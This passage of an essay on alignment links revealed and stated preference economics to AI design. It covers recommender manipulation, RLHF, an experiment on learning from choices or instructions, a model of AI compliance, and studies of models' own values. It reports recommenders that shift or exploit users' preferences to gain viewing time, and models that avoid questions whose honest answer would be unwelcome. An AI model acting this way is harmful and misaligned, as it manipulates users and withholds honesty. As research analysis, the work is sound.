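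For the assistant's user, the right kind of evidence might be that at nine she thinks the ten-minute lesson takes an hour, or that she expects to stop after one video but usually watches for two hours. Regretting the evening wouldn't be enough. The evidence can come from brain scans, a simple test of what she knows, or her own statement that she misunderstood something. So Bernheim and Rangel let people's statements help decide which choices count, but not replace them. Some economists who study taxation apply the same idea. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* describes work that assumes shoppers maximize utility when the price they see includes tax.

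This approach still relies on some theory. The decision about which choices are suspect and the line between options and ancillary conditions are both normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. But the approach lets people argue about a narrower, partly factual question, such as whether the user knew how long the lesson was, instead of about what she really wants.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that if the designer asks her which of her choices should count, her answer is just another choice, made in a situation of its own. If she answers in the morning, she is again choosing at a distance from temptation, and the original question was whether to trust her at that distance. Adding her answer to the domain can only remove a ranking, not create one, because it is one more occasion on which she may choose differently. To rank the lesson first, the designer would have to rule that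 her answer overrides her choices at nine. He could ask her whether such answers should override ordinary choices, but then he would need a reason to trust that reply, and so on without end. Her replies to these successive questions might also contradict one another.

The regress is a problem for alignment proposals that rely on reflective endorsement, the idea that an AI should follow the wishes a person approves of on reflection. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) want recommenders to learn users' meta-preferences, or what users think of their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film, for instance, and wish she didn't. They suggest that a recommender should ask permission before showing something that would change a user's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers. They concede that the recommender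 might then influence the user's meta-preferences instead, and that there can be any number of higher levels. They don't cite Bernheim and Rangel, though *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites both papers.

Ashton and Franklin's best reason for stopping at the second level is that meta-preferences are more stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. Stability probably makes a wish harder to manipulate, but a stable wish can still rest on false beliefs. Reflective endorsement can still matter despite the regress, but it needs some authority besides being a choice about choices, such as the person having been better informed when she gave it. But if better information is what matters, the designer can apply the same test directly to her ordinary choices.

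### When the assistant sets the conditions

In the user's case the ancillary condition was the time of day, which nobody controls. But an assistant can set many such conditions by choosing when to ask, how to word the question and what to show first. It may also have an incentive to do so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that a recommender trained to maximize a long-run objective gains by shifting users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

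P* alone gives no grounds for condemning this. Suppose that at nine the user picks the lesson if the assistant lists it first, and the feed if a video is already playing. She has chosen each with the other available, so neither ranks above the other, and moving her from the lesson to the feed counts as neither a harm nor an improvement. Bernheim and Rangel derive the general result in terms of money. When only the ancillary condition changes, the payment needed to guarantee that the person is better off is never below zero, and the payment below which she is certainly worse off is never above zero. The welfare effect is therefore always ambiguous. That caution is reasonable for an economist judging a default rule, but it would leave an assistant that earns money from viewing time free to steer her to the feed.

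Manipulation can even erase existing P* rankings. The ranking x P* y holds only if the person never chooses y when x is available, so a single exception undoes it. If the assistant mislabels the advert feed and the user picks it once with both other options available, P* no longer ranks either of them above it. An assistant barred only from options that P* ranks lower could then show her adverts, and further manipulation would remove more of its restrictions.

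Bernheim and Rangel allow an evaluator to exclude situations that "confuse or manipulate" the person, and excluding the mislabelled feed would restore the ranking. But someone has to identify the manipulation first, and Bernheim and Rangel's test of misperceived options detects only some of it. It probably misses a video that starts playing by itself when the user knows exactly what she is choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann run into the same difficulty in an appendix. They say an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour scores badly by that function, but applying this definition requires already knowing the function. If an AI has talked someone into wanting something, her behaviour fits both a rational person with a new reward function and a manipulated person with the old one.

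*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, suggests a different test, which rules out some manipulation without first excluding any preferences. An AI's policy is allowed only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person has or could come to have. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob gives the first exposure −100, but it converts him, and he then gives each further one +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as they come in will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Converting Bob fails the test because it scores below doing nothing under his original reward function.

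This test closely resembles P*. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if the person maximizes some utility function under each ancillary condition, and every menu can occur under every condition, then x P* y holds exactly when all those utility functions rank x above y. Both criteria require unanimity, but Carroll and colleagues add that the AI does nothing by default when the person's possible selves disagree. As a result, the AI may almost never be allowed to act. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. The test also assumes that the AI can do nothing, but it is hard to define what doing nothing means for a feed.

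Excluding mistaken or manipulated choices also requires knowing where people go wrong, and that knowledge is dangerous. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues that it is worse for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. An AI that knows only people's weaknesses can get its way by exploiting them, whereas one that knows only their values has to offer them something they want.

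Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated recommender whose goal is to get users to finish a video. Each video has five features that people may value, such as genre and storyline, and five that hook them, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user finishes it is exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²), where Δ_R is the video's distance from the user's preferences and Δ_p is its distance from the user's weaknesses. The benefit to the user is 10 − 100Δ_R², which depends only on preferences. Doing something else has a benefit of zero.

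A recommender that knew both sets of features got users to finish about 77% of the time but left them worse off, with an average score of about −2.4. One that simply chose the video that best fitted the user's preferences got users to finish only 46% of the time, but their average score was about +3. Among the recommenders that pursued completed views, the one that began with knowledge of preferences did the least harm, while the one that began with knowledge of weaknesses initially exploited them as fully as it could. As these recommenders learned, their users' average scores all moved towards −2.4. The simulation therefore supports a somewhat different conclusion from the one Gorman and Armstrong emphasize. A recommender's goal had a more lasting effect than its initial knowledge. Gorman and Armstrong also assumed from the start that hooks are worth nothing to the user.

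They recommend that AI systems learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases and using them to infer values from behaviour. That advice is hard to combine with Bernheim and Rangel's method, because someone has to know when people misperceive their options to decide which choices to leave out. Outside researchers might partly solve this by studying users' mistakes themselves and giving the recommender only the choices that remain. But the recommender would still learn about users' weaknesses by watching what users finish, as the simulated recommenders did.

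## Should an AI follow what people choose or what they say?

Because choices mislead, some alignment writers would be more cautious about learning a person's preferences from behaviour, but would still do it. Others conclude that an AI shouldn't aim at preferences at all, whether revealed or stated.

### Preferences and their critics

Stuart Russell made the best-known case for preferences in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He uses the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, to warn against machines that pursue a literal instruction. He proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain about what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of evidence. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is a sign that it has misread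 their preferences.

Behaviour in this broad sense can include speech, since giving an order is an action. An instruction is then one more piece of evidence to interpret, much as self-reports are for Beshears and colleagues. Russell probably didn't get the idea from them, since he and Ng published their inverse reinforcement learning algorithms eight years before the 2008 paper.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, grants that an AI can easily observe behaviour and react to it in real time, but he finds three problems with revealed preferences. People want things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or heavy discounting of the future. They have preferences, some malicious, about how other people should live. They also adapt to hardship, so someone who has had few opportunities may want little and believe she is entitled to no more. Only the first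 problem gives a designer much reason to ask people what they want instead of watching them. Someone who wants to control her neighbours' private lives may well say so, and someone who has adapted to deprivation will probably report modest wishes too.

Gabriel would therefore align AI with principles, which can combine a user's directions with fixed limits. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles instead of trying to identify the true ones.

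Part of Gabriel's argument comes directly from economics. He cites Sen's 1973 paper, alongside Armstrong and Mindermann, for the point that inferring preferences from behaviour may require controversial assumptions about rationality. He also quotes a later book by Sen on adaptation to hardship. Gabriel notes that people's choices can differ systematically from what is good for them. Beshears and colleagues start from the same point, but Gabriel cites the political philosopher Will Kymlicka for it.

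In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further, arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so ranking those preferences leaves out what matters most about them. They add that some values may be impossible to weigh on a single scale. They want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate and agree on standards suited to its social role, and the system to meet those standards. A tutoring system that writes a pupil's essays because she always picks that option would satisfy her revealed preference but still be a bad tutor. They trace the approach they reject to the economic tradition of revealed preference, and use Armstrong and Mindermann's result to argue that a machine can't simply learn people's biases along with their preferences.

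*Full-Stack Alignment*, whose authors include both Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan, proposes "thick models of value". These would record why someone wants something and how her values support one another, so that an AI could tell a lasting value from a fad or an addiction. For example, an assistant helping a user with her health might learn that she cares more about energy and enjoyment than about living as long as possible. The paper concedes that such models are still mostly theoretical.

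The paper draws explicitly on the economists' work, naming Sen as a critic of revealed preference and taking up both the contrast between normative preferences and behaviour and Bernheim and Rangel's term "ancillary conditions". But it describes ancillary conditions as conditions "like addiction" under which economists exclude choices, whereas for Bernheim and Rangel every choice is made under ancillary conditions. The paper also argues that excluding choices requires a judgement from outside the choices themselves. This applies to thick models too, since someone has to decide which of a user's concerns are values and which are fads.

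Defenders of preferences can reply that these proposals give that power to somebody else. Suppose a retired man asks an assistant to help him plan a solo voyage across the Atlantic. An assistant that aims at his preferences should help him do it well, but one that follows a committee's standards for a good assistant might try to talk him out of going, and he couldn't object that it had failed to do its job. Gabriel himself asks how to avoid a situation in which "some people simply impose their views on others". Negotiating the standards doesn't fully remove this worry, because the negotiators would be expressing their own preferences about them, and the man might be outvoted.

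This is a good reply where a choice mainly affects the chooser. It doesn't solve Gabriel's second problem, because a right to run one's own life gives nobody authority over other people. It also doesn't settle what the assistant should do if the man books the voyage every winter and cancels it every spring. Agreed standards could sensibly limit what an assistant may do, with the user's preferences deciding the rest, which is close to Gabriel's proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept learning from preferences in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another.

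### What kind of evidence RLHF uses

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% didn't define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them and 9% based them on principles. These figures probably overstate how far preferences dominate the field, because they sampled papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about RLHF. The 79% figure is also uncertain, since the readers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values.

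Smart and colleagues also claim that RLHF rests on revealed preference theory. They attribute the theory to economics in general and cite nothing by Samuelson, Sen, Beshears or Bernheim.

The claim is at best half right. An RLHF rater is usually judging answers to someone else's question. Unlike a shopper, who has to live with what she buys, the rater doesn't have to act on the advice, pay for it or do without the answer she rejected, so her verdict is closer to a survey answer than to a purchase. Smart and colleagues even quote OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 this way and described the result as aligned with the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also class direct comparisons between options as stated preferences. But the 94 papers were scored as using either "revealed preferences" or "prescribed principles", with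 no category for stated preferences.

RLHF does share its mathematics with the study of choice. A common model assumes that someone picks option c with a probability proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. For two answers a and b, this gives

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(a) − U(b))))

If β is 1 and raters pick a 73% of the time, the estimated score for a is one unit higher than the score for b. The formula works equally well on purchases, survey answers and guesses about what an employer wants to hear, so its fit to raters' verdicts doesn't show that those verdicts are revealed preferences.

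Some verdicts may not express the rater's preferences. If her instructions tell her to mark the less harmful answer, she is judging the answers against a standard, and she might personally prefer the more harmful one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize applied work for confusing such judgements with what people prefer all things considered. By contrast, a user who picks one of two answers to her own question and then relies on it is doing something much closer to choosing. Economists' long-standing doubts about surveys therefore apply to RLHF at least as much as Sen's doubts about choices do.

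### An experiment with choices and instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person first chose between two lotteries 13 times. Then, while able to look back at those choices, she wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for her between similar lotteries. She then made 13 new choices herself. To predict them, one AI, running on Claude Opus 4.5, was given only her first 13 choices, and another was given only her instructions.

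Ellis and Huang gave each participant's instructions real consequences by drawing one of four sets of decisions at random and paying out one lottery from it. Three of the sets came from AIs acting on her choices or instructions, and the fourth contained her own decisions, so vague instructions could cost her money. They didn't tell her that her later choices would serve as the test, so she had no reason to make them match what she had written.

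The AI that saw a person's past choices predicted 74% of her later ones, and the AI that saw her instructions predicted 71%, a small but statistically reliable difference. An AI with no information about her predicted 65%, so her choices added nine points and her instructions six. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as the choices didn't come from the easiest pairs.

The problem seems to have been how people wrote, since a written description could contain the information. When Claude described each person based on the 13 choices, an AI that read the description predicted 73%. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, and the human ones 239. An assistant could perhaps draft such a description and let the user correct it, though Ellis and Huang didn't test that.

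Choices were the better guide for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, while the two did equally well for the remaining 27% (the figures are rounded). With only 13 predictions per person, one lucky guess can move someone from one group to another, so people may differ less than this suggests. But part of the difference is related to how often people's preferences reverse in a way that violates expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. For example, some people take a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40, yet take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so under the theory the ranking should stay the same. Ellis and Huang gave everyone four opportunities to show such a reversal. Among people who showed none, choices and instructions predicted about equally well. Each reversal lowered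 accuracy by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 for choices, perhaps because such preferences are harder to put into words.

People were also bad at telling which kind of evidence suited them. When they were asked which AI should act for them, 56% picked the more accurate one, excluding ties, which is not reliably better than chance. So letting users decide whether an assistant should learn from their choices or their words wouldn't solve the problem.

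The study used later choices as its standard throughout, so it measures prediction, not welfare. Suppose someone writes "always take the higher average payment" and then takes a sure $30 instead. The study counts her instruction as a failure, but she might say that the instruction was right and she lost her nerve. Present bias would make this problem worse, because an assistant that learned from someone's record of not saving would also not save for her. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases, which they leave to future research.

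An assistant will often know both what people chose and what they said, and which one it follows may depend on who built it. When the choices and the instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

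### Whose preferences does the assistant follow?

Ellis and Huang assume that the AI is trying to carry out the person's wishes. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, drops that assumption and asks whether an outsider could tell from an assistant's choices that it has preferences of its own. His Luce Alignment Model takes its name from R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed that each option has a fixed weight and that people choose it in proportion to that weight. The AI's probability of choosing x from a menu S is

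α · u(x)/Σu + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σv

where u gives the person's weights, v gives the AI's own, and each sum runs over the options in S. The number α, which Suleymanov calls compliance, is the probability that the AI follows the person. Alignment, in his terms, is how similar u and v are. An AI with very different preferences can still choose exactly as the person would if α is 1, but then even a small drop in compliance could do her a lot of harm.

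Suppose a travel assistant has α = 1/2. The person's weights are 3 for the train, 1 for the bus and 6 for the plane, and the AI's own weights are 1, 3 and 1.

| Menu | Person alone | AI's own preferences | What the assistant books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, bus | 75%, 25% | 25%, 75% | 50%, 50% |
| Train, bus, plane | 30%, 10%, 60% | 20%, 60%, 20% | 25%, 35%, 40% |

Under Luce's rule, adding the plane should not change the ratio of train to bus bookings. The ratio stays at 3:1 under the person's preferences and 1:3 under the AI's own, but in the assistant's bookings it changes from 1:1 to 5:7. The person would usually take the plane when it is available, so more of the train and bus bookings reflect the AI's preference for buses. Suleymanov proves that such a shift must occur on some menu unless the AI always follows the person, never follows her, or shares her preferences.

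If an analyst can also observe the person's own choices, she can use the shift to work out everything in the model. She subtracts α times the person's percentages from the assistant's. With the correct α, the remainder is the AI's own share, so its ratio of train to bus must be the same on both menus. In the example, only α = 1/2 meets this condition. It leaves 12.5 points for the train and 37.5 for the bus on the short menu, and 10 and 30 on the long one, a ratio of 1 to 3 both times.

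If the analyst sees only the assistant's bookings, she can't tell which preferences are the person's, because swapping u and v and replacing α with 1 − α produces the same bookings. Suleymanov shows that with at least four options the analyst can almost always recover the two sets of weights, and so how far apart they are, but not which set belongs to the person. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a preference and its opposite can explain the same behaviour. Here, though, even a little stated preference would help, because the person could show which set is hers by saying whether she prefers trains or buses.

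The method depends heavily on Luce's rule, which people often break. If a second bus company opens on the same route, it will probably take passengers from the first and leave the train about as full as before. An assistant that copied its user perfectly would show the same shift in its bookings, and an analyst who saw only those bookings might wrongly conclude that the assistant had an agenda of its own.

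### What AI models say they value

Researchers also use "stated" and "revealed" for the values of AI models themselves, which is a separate question from how an AI should learn what people want. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose from budgets, as Samuelson's consumers do, and found that its choices mostly but not always satisfied the axioms of revealed preference. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) found in *Alignment Revisited* that small changes to a scenario often led a model to act against a principle it had endorsed. They cite Beshears and colleagues on the similar gap between what people report and what they choose.

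In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how two models ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. For the stated ranking, they asked the models which of two values mattered more. For the revealed ranking, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, called AIRiskDilemmas, and counted which values supported the actions the models picked. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but their choices in the dilemmas ranked it first. With only 16 values, neither correlation is reliably different from zero, so the stated rankings were no guide to the models' choices but were not clearly the reverse of them.

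A retest suggests that these figures depend heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models the same dilemmas but sometimes let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". When models could give these answers only to the abstract questions, the correlations rose markedly (from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one Llama model), because only their firmer opinions counted. When models could also give them in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because many models declined to choose so often that few decisions were left to rank.

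Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied medical decisions instead of abstract values. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From the answers, they inferred how much weight each model gave to avoiding a missed disease, compared with a false alarm or a deferral. They also asked the models to state these weights. For GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, the stated weights matched 24% of its decisions and the inferred weights matched 82%. On its high setting, the figures were 58% and 75%. The comparison favours the inferred weights, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions. The inferred weights also changed when the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, which made the model more decisive, much as an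 ancillary condition changes a person's choice.

In most of these experiments, even the "revealed" choices are hypothetical, since the model only says what it would do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Gu and colleagues in *AI Revealed Preferences*, and it applies equally to AIRiskDilemmas. Citing Samuelson's 1948 article, they had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the chosen one. The models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. They also strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A user would not notice this avoidance from the answers she received.

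These choices resemble purchases more than a rater's verdict does, because the model has to do the task it picks, but it is unclear whether a tedious task leaves a model any worse off. Wang and colleagues avoid the issue by defining a preference as a disposition to choose, as recent defenders of revealed preference do for people. Under that definition, their results can help predict which tasks a model will pick, but they don't show that the model is better off for picking them.
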